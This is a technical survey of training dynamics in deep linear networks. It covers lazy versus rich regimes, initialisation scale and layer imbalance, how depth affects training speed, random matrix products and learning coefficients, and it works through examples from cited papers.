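Training is lazy when the preconditioner J Jᵀ stays nearly constant, so the network behaves like its linearisation around its starting parameters. It is rich when the preconditioner and the internal features both change substantially. In *Get rich quick*, Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024) treat these as the ends of a spectrum and place a network on it by how much its neural tangent kernel, the preconditioner evaluated on the training inputs, changes during training.

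The smallest model that can do both has one input, fixed at 1, and m hidden units:

f = c Σ aᵢbᵢ

where c is a fixed multiplier. Let e be the derivative of the loss with respect to f. Each pair of weights follows the same equations as in y = abx, apart from the factor c, and therefore

df/dt = −K e, with K = c²(‖a‖² + ‖b‖²)

dK/dt = −4c² e f

K is the preconditioner, which sets how fast f responds to its error. Multiplying the last equation by K gives K dK/dt = 4c² f df/dt, so K² − 4c²f² stays constant.

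Suppose f starts at 0 with ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² = 2m, the typical value for weights of variance one, and training takes f to 1.

| Multiplier c | Hidden units | K at the start | K when f = 1 | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/√m | 1 | 2 | 2.83 | 1.41 |
| 1/√m | 100 | 2 | 2.01 | 1.005 |
| 1/m | 1 | 2 | 2.83 | 1.41 |
| 1/m | 100 | 0.02 | 0.028 | 1.41 |

With c = 1/√m, the network becomes lazier as it gets wider. With c = 1/m, K grows by the same factor, √2, at every width. K is smaller in wide networks, but multiplying the step size by m compensates.

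The growth factor is √(1 + 1/(cm)²), which depends only on the product cm, so one hidden unit with c = 10 is exactly as lazy as 100 units with c = 0.1. The multiplier attached to width is therefore part of the parametrisation, and it must be specified before we can say what widening the network does. Kunin and colleagues cite a more general 2018 result by Chizat, Oyallon and Bach that any finite-width model whose output starts at zero becomes lazy if its output is multiplied by a large enough constant.

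*Three Mechanisms of Feature Learning in a Linear Network* (Xu and Ziyin, 2024) solves this model exactly for any width and any starting weights, provided that all inputs lie on one line. In the solution, the squared learning speed is the sum of a term set by the target and a term set by the starting weights, and training is lazy when the second term dominates. The paper also tracks the angle between the two layers. If a and b start at right angles with equal lengths, the cosine of that angle reaches 0.71 with c = 1/m, but only 0.10 with c = 1/√m and 100 units. The lazy network's layers stay nearly perpendicular, so it needs much larger weights than a well-aligned network to produce the same output.

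Xu and Ziyin saw something similar when they trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 from different starting scales. Every network reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training images, but those with larger starting weights ended with larger weights and lower test accuracy. The function class was the same throughout, but changing the scale also changes the starting function, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of scale on the path gradient descent takes.

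### Lazy in some directions, rich in others

The same calculation has a matrix version. Tu, Aranguri and Jacot (2024), in *Mixed Dynamics In Linear Networks*, proved that a wide two-layer network with independent Gaussian weights approximately follows

dW/dt = −(WWᵀ + ε⁴m²I)^(1/2) G − G (WᵀW + ε⁴m²I)^(1/2)

Without the terms in ε⁴m², this is the balanced equation. With them, a singular value σ moves at a rate proportional to √(σ² + ε⁴m²), which stays close to ε²m while σ is well below ε²m and is nearly proportional to σ once σ is well above it. (In the one-input example, this threshold is cm if we absorb the multiplier into the weights.) So one network can have some singular values that are lazy and others that are rich at the same time.

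When m is much larger than d, all the singular values start below the threshold, so training begins with a short lazy phase. Tu and colleagues argue that this phase is useful because it aligns the network with the data before the faster growth begins. A balanced network has no such phase, and its singular values can get stuck at zero if they start with the wrong alignment.

They applied the equation to a low-rank d × d matrix observed in full, but with noise. The true matrix has singular values proportional to d, while those of typical noise are only about √d. If ε²m is much smaller than d, the true singular values cross the threshold early and converge while the learned matrix still contains almost no noise, so the error is close to zero for a while. If ε²m is much larger than d, the network learns signal and noise at the same relative rate, and the error never gets close to zero.

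This result applies only to the path of training, because every entry is observed and a network of any width eventually fits the noise too. Moving further into the rich regime lowers the best error reached during training, but the network takes longer to reach it. Tu and colleagues also calculate that the purely lazy case needs more than about d² hidden units to keep the entries of the starting matrix small. For a 100 × 100 matrix, that is around 10,000 units, which could explain why lazy training is rare in practice. The estimate assumes a low-rank target; without that structure, a width of order d can be enough.

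### Different paths, same endpoint

With a single output, even a large difference in the path may not change the endpoint. We can see this by giving the one-input model a second input that is zero in the training data, so that it trains on input (1, 0) with output 1. The first-layer weights on the second input do not change during training. For random weights of variance one, and layers that start perpendicular and equal in length, the trained model's prediction for (0, 1) is random with mean zero. Its standard deviation is about 1 for c = 1/√m with 100 hidden units. For c = 1/m, it is 0.12 with 100 units and 0.012 with 10,000.

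Nearly all of the rich network's large apparent advantage here existed before training, when the standard deviations were 1 and 0.1. If we subtract each network's starting output from its prediction, both results tend to the minimum-norm answer, zero, as the width grows.

*Infinite-Width Limit of Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Chizat, Colombo and colleagues, 2022) proves a result of this kind for three layers. It uses the maximal update parametrisation (µP), which chooses each layer's starting variance and step size so that training keeps changing the features at every width. In the example, µP corresponds to c = 1/m. As m grows, the function approaches the path of an infinitely wide linear network with a deterministic start, and its squared distance from that path shrinks roughly as 1/m. The path stays nonlinear in the limit, but with the squared loss and gradient flow, the infinitely wide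 network converges to the minimum-norm solution, as does a one-layer model started at zero.

In this limit, each weight in the middle layer starts at a size of about 1/√m and changes by only about 1/m, which is a change of around 1 per cent with 10,000 units. These changes still matter because they are coordinated. The largest singular value of a random matrix with entries of size 1/√m is about 2, and for a rank-one matrix with entries of size 1/m, it is about 1. Small changes in individual weights are therefore not good evidence that a network is lazy.

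A gradient step can change a network's features without changing the final fit. In *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026) took one gradient step from a random start in a very wide network, then fitted a linear regression on each layer's features. The step stretches the features along one direction, given by the correlation between inputs and outputs. The stretch in layer ℓ has strength proportional to ℓ(ℓ+1)(2ℓ+1)/6, so it is 14 times as strong in the third hidden layer as in the first. Without a penalty, however, the regression makes exactly the same predictions as it would on the original inputs. The stretched direction lies in the span of the training inputs, where a perfect fit fully determines the predictor. In the remaining directions, the minimum-norm solution still sets the predictor to zero.

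The new features matter once the regression includes a ridge penalty, which shrinks its coefficients. The features then scale up all the predictions by the same factor, which undoes some of the shrinkage. Bhandarkar and Hanin proved that this can reduce test error when the inputs vary unusually strongly along a direction related to the target. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, ridge regression with the new features never beats a well-tuned ridge regression on the original inputs.

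*The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics* (Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae, 2026) studies a two-layer network trained from very small random weights. In one simulation, the inputs had 21 times more variance along one direction than along any other, and the target vector lay about 73 degrees from that direction. The network's weights first grew along the input–output correlation, which was about 9 degrees from the high-variance direction, and then turned sharply towards the target. Stopping at the turn would give a very different function from training to the end. But when there are fewer examples than input dimensions, the paper's formula for the final test error is the same as for the minimum-norm solution, so the detour doesn't affect it.

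The choice of width scaling also affects whether engineers can tune the learning rate on a small network and reuse it on a large one, which they call hyperparameter transfer. In *Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization*, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025) derived equations for the loss after a fixed number of steps, with random weights and random data. The best learning rate stayed about the same across widths under µP but rose with width under the scaling that corresponds to c = 1/√m.

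In the one-input example with loss ½(f − 1)², gradient descent is stable near the solution only if the step size is below 2/K. For c = 1/√m, this limit rises from 0.71 with one unit to 0.995 with 100. For c = 1/m, with steps multiplied by m, the corresponding limit is 0.71 at every width. Bordelon and Pehlevan found a similar effect for depth in residual networks, where each layer adds its output to its input. The best learning rate shifted by orders of magnitude with depth unless they divided each layer's contribution by the square root of the number of layers. These effects on the step size do not determine which perfect fit training would eventually reach.

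### From saddle to saddle

When there are several outputs and some entries are missing, the starting scale does change the endpoint. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (Jacot, Ged and colleagues, 2021) studies networks whose starting weights have variance m^(−γ). With two layers, the threshold ε²m is then m^(1−γ), which grows with width when γ < 1 and shrinks when γ > 1.

Width and starting scale affect how far the network starts from the nearest global minimum and from the nearest saddle, a point where the gradient is zero although the loss can still fall in some direction. The point where all the weights are zero is normally a saddle. If a two-layer network is made 100 times wider with γ = ½, the distance to the nearest minimum shrinks by a factor of about three, and the distance to the nearest saddle grows by about the same factor. With γ = 2, the distance to the saddle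 shrinks by a factor of ten and the distance to the minimum hardly changes. A very wide lazy network fits the data almost where it starts, so its predictions for the missing entries stay close to those its random starting weights gave.

Jacot and colleagues studied the opposite extreme, fixing the width and letting the size of all the weights go to zero. They proved that the network then leaves the origin as if it had a single hidden unit per layer and approaches a point where every weight matrix has rank one. They assumed that one direction of steepest descent is stronger than the rest. The result holds with probability one for up to three layers, and with probability at least one half for more. Unless the rank-one solution already fits the data, it is another saddle, and they conjecture that training then passes through saddles of rank two, three and so on.

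This is again the greedy search of Li, Luo and Lyu, but for deep networks it no longer requires a balanced start. The later steps remain a conjecture because the network might approach the next saddle from an unfavourable direction, and because in deep networks the loss around that saddle has a different shape from the loss around the origin. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) studies the first escape in ReLU networks. Experiments had shown similar plateaus in these networks, but earlier theory for deep nonlinear networks had relied on an equivalence to linear ones.

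Jacot and colleagues trained networks to complete a 30 × 30 matrix of rank one from 20 per cent of its entries. With large starting weights, the solutions had almost full rank, and their test error was about the same as that of predicting zero everywhere, or worse. With small starting weights, the test error approached zero. The transition between these two outcomes became sharper as the networks got wider. Smaller starting weights also slow training, because the time gradient descent spends near the first saddle grows without limit as the starting weights shrink.

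### When the layers start at different scales

So far "large" and "small" have referred to all the layers together. Changing the layers' relative sizes can move the endpoint even when the starting function is the same. For one hidden unit with β = aw, where a is a number and w is a vector, gradient flow keeps δ = a² − ‖w‖² constant. Kunin and colleagues show that the preconditioner multiplies the part of the gradient along β by κ = √(δ² + 4‖β‖²) and the part perpendicular to β by (κ + δ)/2.

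If a is much larger than w, these multipliers are nearly equal and training resembles ordinary gradient descent on β. If w is much larger, the perpendicular multiplier almost vanishes, because training mostly changes a, which can only change the length of β. Training first fits the data as well as it can without turning β, then turns β slowly if any error remains.

In the earlier regression problem, the training example has input (1, 0) and output 1, and β starts at (0.1, 0.1). We can calculate the final β₂ exactly for each δ.

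| δ = a² − ‖w‖² | Final β₂ |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.126 |
| 0 (balanced) | 0.271 |
| −1 | 0.632 |
| −10 | 0.981 |

All five networks start as the same function and fit the same data. Their results differ more than the results for one and ten balanced layers do from this starting point.

The imbalance δ still affects the result when the starting function is small. If β starts at (0.000001, 0.000001) with δ = −1, β₂ ends at 0.62, compared with 0.0008 in the balanced network. Azulay and colleagues derived the endpoint for δ ≥ 0, where the solution approaches the minimum-norm one as the starting function shrinks to zero. Kunin and colleagues extended the formula to negative δ, where the solution instead tends to preserve the starting direction. This behaviour depends on having few hidden units. With many units pointing in different directions, β can move easily in every direction, and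 a large imbalance of either sign makes training lazy.

In two-layer diagonal networks, starting the layers at unequal scales weakens the preference for sparse solutions. Azulay and colleagues showed that the scale α in the earlier formula becomes (u² + v²)/2 when each coefficient is the difference of two products that both start with factors u and v. In the example with input (1, 2) and output 5, β₁ ends at 0.016 when u = v = 0.01, but at about 0.81 when u = 1 and v = 0.0001, although the product uv is the same. In their simulations with 1,000 features, five of them relevant, and 100 examples, strongly unequal layers could keep the test error high even at very small starting scales.

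In linear networks, training is richest when the layers start with weights of equal scale. Kunin and colleagues found that this rule fails for ReLU networks. In these networks, the direction of a hidden unit's incoming weights determines which inputs activate it. If those weights are small and the outgoing weight is large, a tiny change in the incoming weights can make the unit respond to different inputs, so the features change quickly although the parameters hardly move. They trained wide two-layer ReLU networks on data generated by a narrow one, varying only the starting weights. Test loss was lowest when the overall scale was small and the weights were larger in the output layer than in the first.

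## Whether extra layers speed up training

Training stops after a finite time, so a parametrisation that changes the speed of training can change the function a user ends up with, even when the limit stays the same. Extra linear layers add no new functions and turn a convex problem into a non-convex one, but they can speed up training or slow it down, depending on the loss, the starting weights and the data.

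### Squared and fourth-power errors

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, gave an early account of the plateaus and rapid drops in error during the training of deep linear networks. They trained with squared error and, according to Arora and colleagues, concluded that added depth slows training modestly.

In 2018 Arora and colleagues tested whether extra layers speed up training on the gas-sensor data. When every model used a step size of 0.001, the three-layer network trained faster than the two-layer one. This is weak evidence for depth, because a factorisation rescales the whole step, and a shallower model might only have needed a larger step size. They therefore tried step sizes from 0.00001 to 0.5 and kept the fastest for each model. At those step sizes, the two- and three-layer networks trained slightly slower than the one-layer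 model with squared error, but much faster with fourth-power error.

Under the fourth-power error, three layers with plain gradient descent also trained faster than a single layer with AdaGrad or AdaDelta, two methods that adapt the step size for each weight. A single layer with Adam was considerably faster than three layers with plain gradient descent, and adding layers made Adam faster still, though the Adam runs used default step sizes.

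### How one coefficient speeds up another

Arora and colleagues explain the difference between the losses with two training points, (1, 0) with output y₁ and (0, 1) with output y₂. Each point determines one coefficient. Let Δᵢ be the error in coefficient i. For a single layer, one step of gradient descent gives

Δᵢ ← (1 − η)Δᵢ with squared error

Δᵢ ← (1 − ηΔᵢ²)Δᵢ with fourth-power error

With squared error, η = 1 fits both points in one step, however different the two outputs are. With fourth-power error and a start near zero, the first coefficient diverges unless η is below about 2/y₁², which is 0.02 when y₁ = 10. If y₂ = 1, the second coefficient needs about 2,500 steps to come within 0.1 of its target even at η = 0.02, because its error is small and the gradient is the cube of the error.

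In a two-layer network, the preconditioner links the coefficients. It multiplies the second coefficient's step by roughly the length of w, which is tiny at first and close to 10 once the first coefficient has been learned. By then Δ₁ is small, so the larger multiplier no longer destabilises the first coefficient. With squared error, by contrast, the stability limit does not loosen as the error shrinks, so a larger multiplier requires a smaller η.

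For a special two-layer case, Arora and colleagues derived a speed-up of at least y₁/(4ε₁), where ε₁ is the starting size of the first coefficient. With y₁ = 1,000 and ε₁ = 0.01, the speed-up is at least 25,000-fold. But the derivation applies the preconditioned step directly to w, using a step size far too large for gradient descent on the factors. If both factors of the first coefficient start at 0.1, their product jumps from 0.01 to about 25 million in one step.

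The speed-up is smaller when the step size is small enough to keep training of the factors stable. For y₁ = 10, with both factors starting at 0.1 and η = 0.004, the first coefficient reaches 10.2 after three steps. The second then moves with an effective step size of about 0.04 and comes within 0.1 of its target after about 1,200 steps, half as many as with a single layer. The gas-sensor runs are better evidence for a large speed-up than the bound is, because they trained the actual factors.

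### The cost of starting near zero

Adding layers does not keep speeding up training if the weights start small. Arora and colleagues also trained networks of four and eight layers with the fourth-power error, drawing the initial weights with standard deviation 0.01. The four-layer network made no visible progress for about 65,000 steps, and the eight-layer network still seemed stuck after 100,000. Every step size they tried for the eight-layer network led to divergence or no convergence.

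If each of N layers has size 0.01, the preconditioner has size 0.01^(2(N−1)), which is 10⁻¹² with four layers and 10⁻²⁸ with eight. A step size large enough to compensate would be far too large once the weights had grown.

Adding 1 to the diagonal entries of each weight matrix removed the stall. Both networks then made progress immediately, and the deeper one again trained faster. This near-identity start also changed the starting function, because the hidden layers had one unit each and the end-to-end vector therefore began near (1, 0, …, 0) instead of near zero. The experiment doesn't show how much of the deeper network's remaining speed-up comes from depth alone.

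### Wide layers avoid the stall

Another remedy is to widen the network. Du and Hu (2019), in *Width Provably Matters in Optimization for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, proved that when a deep linear network is wide enough and starts from ordinary random weights, gradient descent on squared error converges at a linear rate, meaning that each step removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining excess loss. As in one-layer regression, bringing that excess below ε takes on the order of κ log(1/ε) steps, where κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of XᵀX, and X is the matrix of training inputs.

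Du and Hu's theorem requires a width of order N·r·κ³·d_out, where r is the rank of the training inputs and d_out is the number of outputs. This expression omits logarithmic factors and a factor for the size of the target. For ten layers, r = 10, κ = 10 and one output, the product is 100,000 before multiplying by an unspecified constant. Du and Hu leave open whether such widths are necessary.

Extra layers can slow training much more when the network is narrow. Du and Hu cite a 2018 result by Shamir for networks with one input, one output and one unit in every hidden layer. When the weights start at standard random values, the number of steps gradient descent needs grows exponentially with depth. The starting function, which multiplies the input by the product of the weights, gives some idea of why. The product of 50 independent standard normal numbers is typically about 10⁻¹⁴ in size, even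 though its mean square is 1. By contrast, a suitably scaled product of wide random matrices changes the length of a given vector by at most about 10 per cent, with high probability.

Du and Hu show that this property survives training. The weights move so little that the preconditioner stays within constant factors of its initial size, so training is close to the lazy regime. The step size must shrink in proportion to 1/N because N layers contribute to each change in the function. Width removes the exponential slowdown with depth in this setting, but the theorem does not show that the deep network has any advantage over a single layer.

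### Hard tasks and easy tasks

For squared error, the early experiments suggested that extra layers slow training slightly. Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae proved in *Depth Improves Training-Time Scaling for Difficult Tasks in Deep Linear Networks* (October 2026) that under gradient flow the long-run effect of extra layers depends on the task.

They let the inputs vary along many independent directions, with variance i^(−a) along the ith. The true coefficient for that direction is i^(−b). They train on the average loss over all possible inputs, without noise, so the training loss is also the test loss. They summarise the difficulty of a task by the exponent

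p = (a + 2b − 1)/a

which they assume is positive. Directions with variance below μ contribute roughly μ^p to the loss of a model that predicts zero. When p is small, much of the target therefore lies in low-variance directions, which gradient descent learns slowly. With a = 2, the values b = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 give p = 0.6, 1 and 1.4.

Training from small weights begins with an escape from zero. Let σ be the common size of the layers, so that the end-to-end vector w has length σ^N. While w is small the gradient is nearly constant, and the size of the preconditioner is σ^(2(N−1)). Therefore

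dσ/dt ∝ σ^(N−1)

The escape time, found by integrating from a starting size s to a size of order 1, is of order 1 for one layer, log(1/s) for two layers, and s^(−(N−2)) for N ≥ 3 layers. For s = 0.01, these expressions give about 4.6 for two layers, 100 for three and 10,000 for four.

Part of this difference arises because the deeper networks start at smaller functions. If we start every network at an end-to-end vector of length 10⁻⁶, the times become 6.9, 100 and 1,000. The escape time still grows with depth, but less steeply.

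### The exponent after escape

Once the network has escaped, Watanabe and colleagues measure progress with a new clock τ, which runs at the speed of the preconditioner:

dτ/dt = ‖w‖^(2−2/N)

By time τ on this clock, a network of any depth has mostly learned the directions with variance well above 1/τ and has hardly begun on those with variance well below it. The remaining loss is proportional to τ^(−p), whatever the depth. Depth therefore affects how quickly a network learns the directions, but the order stays broadly the same.

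The clock's speed depends on how far w grows. When p is below 1, the squared length of w increases as τ^(1−p), because each newly learned direction adds appreciably to it. Substituting this into the clock equation gives

dτ/dt ∝ τ^((1−p)(N−1)/N)

and so τ grows as t^(N/(1+p(N−1))), where t now counts time after the escape. Since the loss is proportional to τ^(−p), it falls as

t^(−pN/(1+p(N−1)))

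When p is above 1, w stays bounded and the clock runs at a roughly constant speed, so the loss falls as t^(−p) at every depth. At exactly p = 1, it falls as t^(−1)(log t)^(−(N−1)/N), so depth changes only the logarithmic factor.

| Layers | Escape time scale, s = 0.01 | Loss exponent, p = 0.6 | Growth in t that cuts the loss 100-fold, p = 0.6 | Loss exponent, p = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | order 1 | 0.60 | 2,154 times | 1.4 |
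| 2 | 4.6 | 0.75 | 464 times | 1.4 |
| 3 | 100 | 0.82 | 278 times | 1.4 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.86 | 215 times | 1.4 |

Each added layer helps less than the one before, and for hard tasks the exponent approaches 1 as the number of layers grows.

The improved exponent does not account for the time a network takes to escape the origin. Ignoring constant factors, a two-layer network on the p = 0.6 task reduces its loss to about 0.001 by time 10,000, by which time a four-layer network started at s = 0.01 is only just leaving the origin. The four-layer network overtakes it at around time 14,300, so two layers give a lower loss if training stops before then.

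For hard tasks, Watanabe and colleagues proved the same exponents for ordinary random weights, with s = 1, where there is no long escape. But the power law lasts only until the network reaches the direction with the smallest variance, and in a finite problem w may not grow enough by then for the power law to be visible. In one experiment with p = 0.4 and 8,192 input dimensions, each layer can in theory grow by at most a factor of roughly 21 with two layers, but 4.6 with four. As the dimension increased, the measured exponents moved closer to the predicted ones, though more slowly in deeper networks.

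Watanabe and colleagues also trained linear networks to distinguish aeroplanes from other images in CIFAR-5M, a dataset of about five million small pictures. They estimated p at 0.478, and the loss did fall faster with depth. When plotted against τ, the curves for one to four layers nearly coincided. In ReLU networks trained on the artificial tasks, deeper networks had lower loss late in training for p = 0.6 but no consistent advantage for p = 1.4. Each of these curves came from a single random start, and depth also changes the function class of a ReLU network.

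### Why an earlier theory gave the same exponent at every depth

Bordelon and Pehlevan predicted in 2025 that the loss on hard tasks falls as t^(−2p/(1+p)) in deep linear networks with any number of layers from two up. The newer theorem agrees for two layers but not for four. At p = 0.6, their formula gives t^(−0.75) for four layers, whereas the theorem gives a faster decline of t^(−0.86).

In both analyses, the error in each direction shrinks according to the total size of the preconditioner accumulated over training. According to Watanabe and colleagues, the analyses differ in how the preconditioner grows. Its size is proportional to ‖w‖ with two layers but to ‖w‖^1.5 with four. Bordelon and Pehlevan used the two-layer relation at every depth and did not derive one for deeper networks. Putting ‖w‖ into the clock equation for every number of layers N gives exactly Bordelon and Pehlevan's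 exponent.

Watanabe and colleagues caution that the results are not directly comparable, because Bordelon and Pehlevan take the width to infinity and allow for small random batches of data. In the setting that Watanabe and colleagues analyse, however, the proof and the simulations both support an exponent that depends on depth. This is hard to test by simulating deep networks, because their measured exponents approach the limit so slowly.

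### Training time and training steps

The theorem concerns time in gradient flow, not the number of steps. With squared error, gradient descent is ordinarily stable only while the product of the step size, the preconditioner and the largest input variance stays below about 2. One step can therefore advance the clock τ by at most about 2 divided by that variance, at any depth. A single layer can take steps close to this limit from the start, so by this estimate extra layers cannot improve the exponent when each model uses its largest stable step size.

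The experiments do not test this, because Watanabe and colleagues used the same step size for every depth within each comparison. The step size was 0.01 in the main artificial tasks and 0.002 for the images. They had scaled the largest input variance to 1 in both cases, so training a single layer would have been stable at step sizes up to almost 2. They list training with discrete steps as one of their theory's open questions. The stability limit would also explain why Arora and colleagues, who tuned the step size for each model, found no speed-up with squared error.

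## Which functions random weights produce

Random starting weights give a random starting function, and two networks with the same function class can differ in how often those weights produce a given function. In the matrix-completion experiments, for example, the deeper networks started from much smaller matrices.

One input and one output are enough to see this. Let w, a and b be independent standard normal numbers, and compare y = wx with y = abx. Both slopes have mean 0 and variance 1, but ab is more often very small or very large. The slope w lies within 0.01 of zero in 0.8 per cent of draws, and ab does in 3.6 per cent. The slope w exceeds 3 in absolute value in 0.27 per cent of draws, and ab does in 2.0 per cent.

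### Wide layers

A wide hidden layer averages this effect away. Suppose a two-layer network has k hidden units and independent weights with mean zero, with variance 1 in the first layer and 1/k in the second. Each entry of the end-to-end matrix is

wᵢⱼ = Σₕ (W₂)ᵢₕ (W₁)ₕⱼ, summed over h = 1, …, k

This is a sum of k independent terms with variance 1/k each, so by the central limit theorem its distribution approaches a standard normal as k grows. Any weighted sum of several entries also approaches a normal distribution, so the entries are jointly Gaussian in the limit. Different entries are uncorrelated at every width, because each term in their product contains a mean-zero weight that appears only once. The entries therefore become independent in the limit, since uncorrelated jointly Gaussian variables are independent.

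At finite width, the matrix entries remain partly dependent. A network with one hidden unit can produce only rank-one matrices, for which w₁₁w₂₂ = w₁₂w₂₁. With Gaussian weights, the average of w₁₁w₁₂w₂₁w₂₂ is then 1. With k hidden units the average is 1/k, and with independent entries it would be 0, so widening the layer gradually removes the dependence that low rank creates.

Alexander and colleagues use a general version of this limit, which holds for any fixed depth as the hidden layers widen and the numbers of inputs and outputs stay fixed. The weights can have any distribution that is symmetric about zero, has finite moments and gives some probability to every neighbourhood of zero. The limit also holds with a nonlinearity such as tanh between the layers. A very wide linear network therefore starts from the same distribution over functions as a single matrix with independent Gaussian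 entries.

### Deep products and their lengths

Depth has the opposite effect if the width stays fixed. Take L layers, each an n × n matrix of independent Gaussian entries with variance 1/n, and apply them to a vector x of length 1. The first layer turns x into a vector of n independent Gaussian numbers, so its squared length is χ²ₙ/n, where χ²ₙ is the sum of the squares of n standard normal numbers. A Gaussian matrix treats all directions alike, so the next layer multiplies the squared length by another independent factor of the same kind. After L layers,

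‖Wx‖² = product of L independent copies of χ²ₙ/n

Hanin and Nica (2018), in *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks*, start from this exact formula. Each factor has mean 1 and mean square 1 + 2/n, which gives

E‖Wx‖⁴ / (E‖Wx‖²)² = (1 + 2/n)^L

The ratio would be 1 if the length never varied. The table gives it for four networks.

| Width n | Layers L | L/n | E‖Wx‖⁴ / (E‖Wx‖²)² |
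|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 0.02 | 1.04 |
| 5 | 10 | 2 | 28.9 |
| 100 | 200 | 2 | 52.5 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 2 | 54.4 |

In the ten-layer network of width 5, the average squared length is 1, but a typical value (the geometric mean) is 0.12. Only about one draw in six gives a squared length above 1, and rare large values raise the average.

The last three rows have very different depths but the same ratio of depth to width. The logarithm of the squared length is a sum of L independent terms, each with variance about 2/n, so its total variance is about 2L/n. Hanin and Nica proved that when depth and width grow together, the logarithm approaches a normal distribution with variance β = 2L/n and mean −β/2. The ratio in the table then tends to e^β, which is 54.6 for L/n = 2.

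This also explains why infinitely wide networks and infinitely deep ones behave differently. The length stops varying if the width goes to infinity first, whereas the typical length shrinks exponentially if the depth does. A result about large networks therefore has to specify how depth and width grow relative to each other.

Beyond its mean and variance, the weight distribution affects Hanin and Nica's formula only through its fourth moment, in a term that becomes small in wide layers. Their result also covers ReLU networks, where it describes how strongly the output responds to a small change in the input. With suitably scaled weights, the variance of the logarithm is about 5L/n for these networks instead of 2L/n.

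### Why deep products are nearly rank one

A long product of random matrices stretches some directions far more than others. We can calculate how fast the difference grows for 2 × 2 matrices with independent standard normal entries. Each layer multiplies a vector's length by a random factor χ₂, the length of a vector with two independent standard normal entries. The layer multiplies areas by the absolute value of its matrix's determinant, which is the area of the parallelogram spanned by the matrix's columns. This parallelogram has base χ₂ and an independent height χ₁, the absolute value of a standard normal number.

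After many layers, the length of a typical vector grows at the same rate as the larger singular value of the product. The area grows as the product of the two singular values, so the smaller one must grow at the rate set by χ₁. The logarithm of their ratio therefore changes in each layer by an average of

E log χ₁ − E log χ₂ = −0.635 − 0.058 = −0.693 = −log 2

The ratio of the smaller to the larger singular value typically halves with every layer, so after ten layers it is on the order of one thousandth. Individual draws vary widely, and after ten layers one standard deviation corresponds to a factor of nearly 60 in either direction.

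In n dimensions, the same argument applied to volumes shows that the ith singular value grows at a rate of E log χₙ₋ᵢ₊₁ per layer. These rates are the Lyapunov exponents of the product. With weights of variance 1/n and large n, the ith singular value changes by a factor of about √((n − i + 1)/n) per layer. For t between 0 and 1, the fraction of these factors below t is t², so their density is 2t. This matches the triangular law that Hanin and Nica attribute to Newman, for products whose depth goes to infinity before their width.

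| Width | Factor by which each layer multiplies the ratio of second to first singular value | Layers that halve the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 5 |
| 100 | 0.995 | 137 |

When layers are wide, it takes about 1.4n layers to halve the ratio of the second-largest singular value to the largest, where n is the number of units per layer. The product of the weight matrices is therefore close to rank one only if the network has many more layers than units per layer. Such a network sends almost every input to a multiple of the same output vector, although its function class still contains every matrix.

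Alexander and colleagues proved a version of this for finite networks, using bounds by Hanin and Paouris on the singular values of Gaussian products. They rescale the weights so that the end-to-end matrix always has norm 1. Without some normalisation, a long product would usually be close to rank one simply because it is close to zero. For any fixed width and distance ε, the probability that the rescaled matrix is more than ε from every rank-one matrix is at most of order 1/L.

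Depth still has some effect when it is small relative to width. If the input and output have the same size n as the hidden layers, the limit with independent Gaussian entries does not apply. Each further layer leaves the expected sum of squared singular values at n but adds about n to the expected sum of their fourth powers. The quantity (Σσ²)²/Σσ⁴, which equals r for a matrix with r equal singular values, is therefore about n/(L + 1) for L layers. For n = 100 it is about 50 with one layer, 33 with two and 20 with four. Before training added its own unevenness, the deeper networks in the completion experiments of Arora and colleagues already had matrices with smaller and more uneven singular values, though these matrices were still far from rank one.

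### How much probability lies near a target

To compare how often random weights come close to a particular function, we can fix a tolerance ε and ask for the probability that the squared error is below it. For the models in this section, when ε is small, this probability is proportional to

ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, the central quantity in singular learning theory. Sumio Watanabe developed this theory for statistical models in which many parameter settings give the same function. Hayashi (2023) describes λ as an intrinsic dimension because it measures how fast the volume of good parameters shrinks as the tolerance tightens. The whole number m affects only the logarithmic factor.

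In y = wx with target slope 1, the squared error is below ε when w is within √ε of 1, which has probability proportional to √ε, so λ = ½. A model with d parameters that all affect the function independently has λ = d/2, because every parameter has to land in an interval of length proportional to √ε. The model y = abx has two parameters, but λ is still ½ because only the product ab has to be close to 1, and a and b can move along a curve of constant ab without changing the error. If the target slope is zero, λ remains ½ but m rises to 2. This adds a logarithmic factor to the probability, which accounts for the surplus of tiny slopes in the opening example.

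### Counting conditions instead of parameters

In *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks*, Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi (2024) showed that λ for a deep linear network is half the codimension (the number of independent conditions that the weights must satisfy to give the target exactly). They showed this by comparing their own geometric calculation with Miki Aoyagi's formula for λ.

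In suitable coordinates, a 5 × 5 target of rank one has a 1 in the top-left corner and zeros everywhere else. Matching its first row and column takes nine conditions, whatever the factorisation. With a single matrix, making the remaining 4 × 4 block zero takes 16 more, so there are 25 conditions in all and λ = 12.5.

In a two-layer network of width 5, the block is a product AB of two 4 × 4 matrices. If A is invertible, AB is zero only when B is zero, which again takes 16 conditions. Requiring A to have rank 2 takes four conditions, and making AB zero then takes only eight more on B. The total falls from 16 to 12, so λ = (9 + 12)/2 = 10.5.

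In wider layers, this sharing adds more conditions than it removes. With width 9, A is a 4 × 8 matrix, and lowering its rank by one adds five conditions on A but removes only four on B. The solution with the fewest conditions therefore leaves A at full rank, and λ returns to 12.5. At width 8 the two numbers are equal, so λ is already 12.5, but m is 2 and the probability has an extra logarithmic factor.

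These values agree with the two-layer formula that Aoyagi and Watanabe published in 2005. *Log canonical threshold and singularities in learning theory* (Aoyagi, 2010) restates that formula in full. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (Aoyagi, 2025) gives a formula for networks of any depth and any widths, which the table uses without the term for biases.

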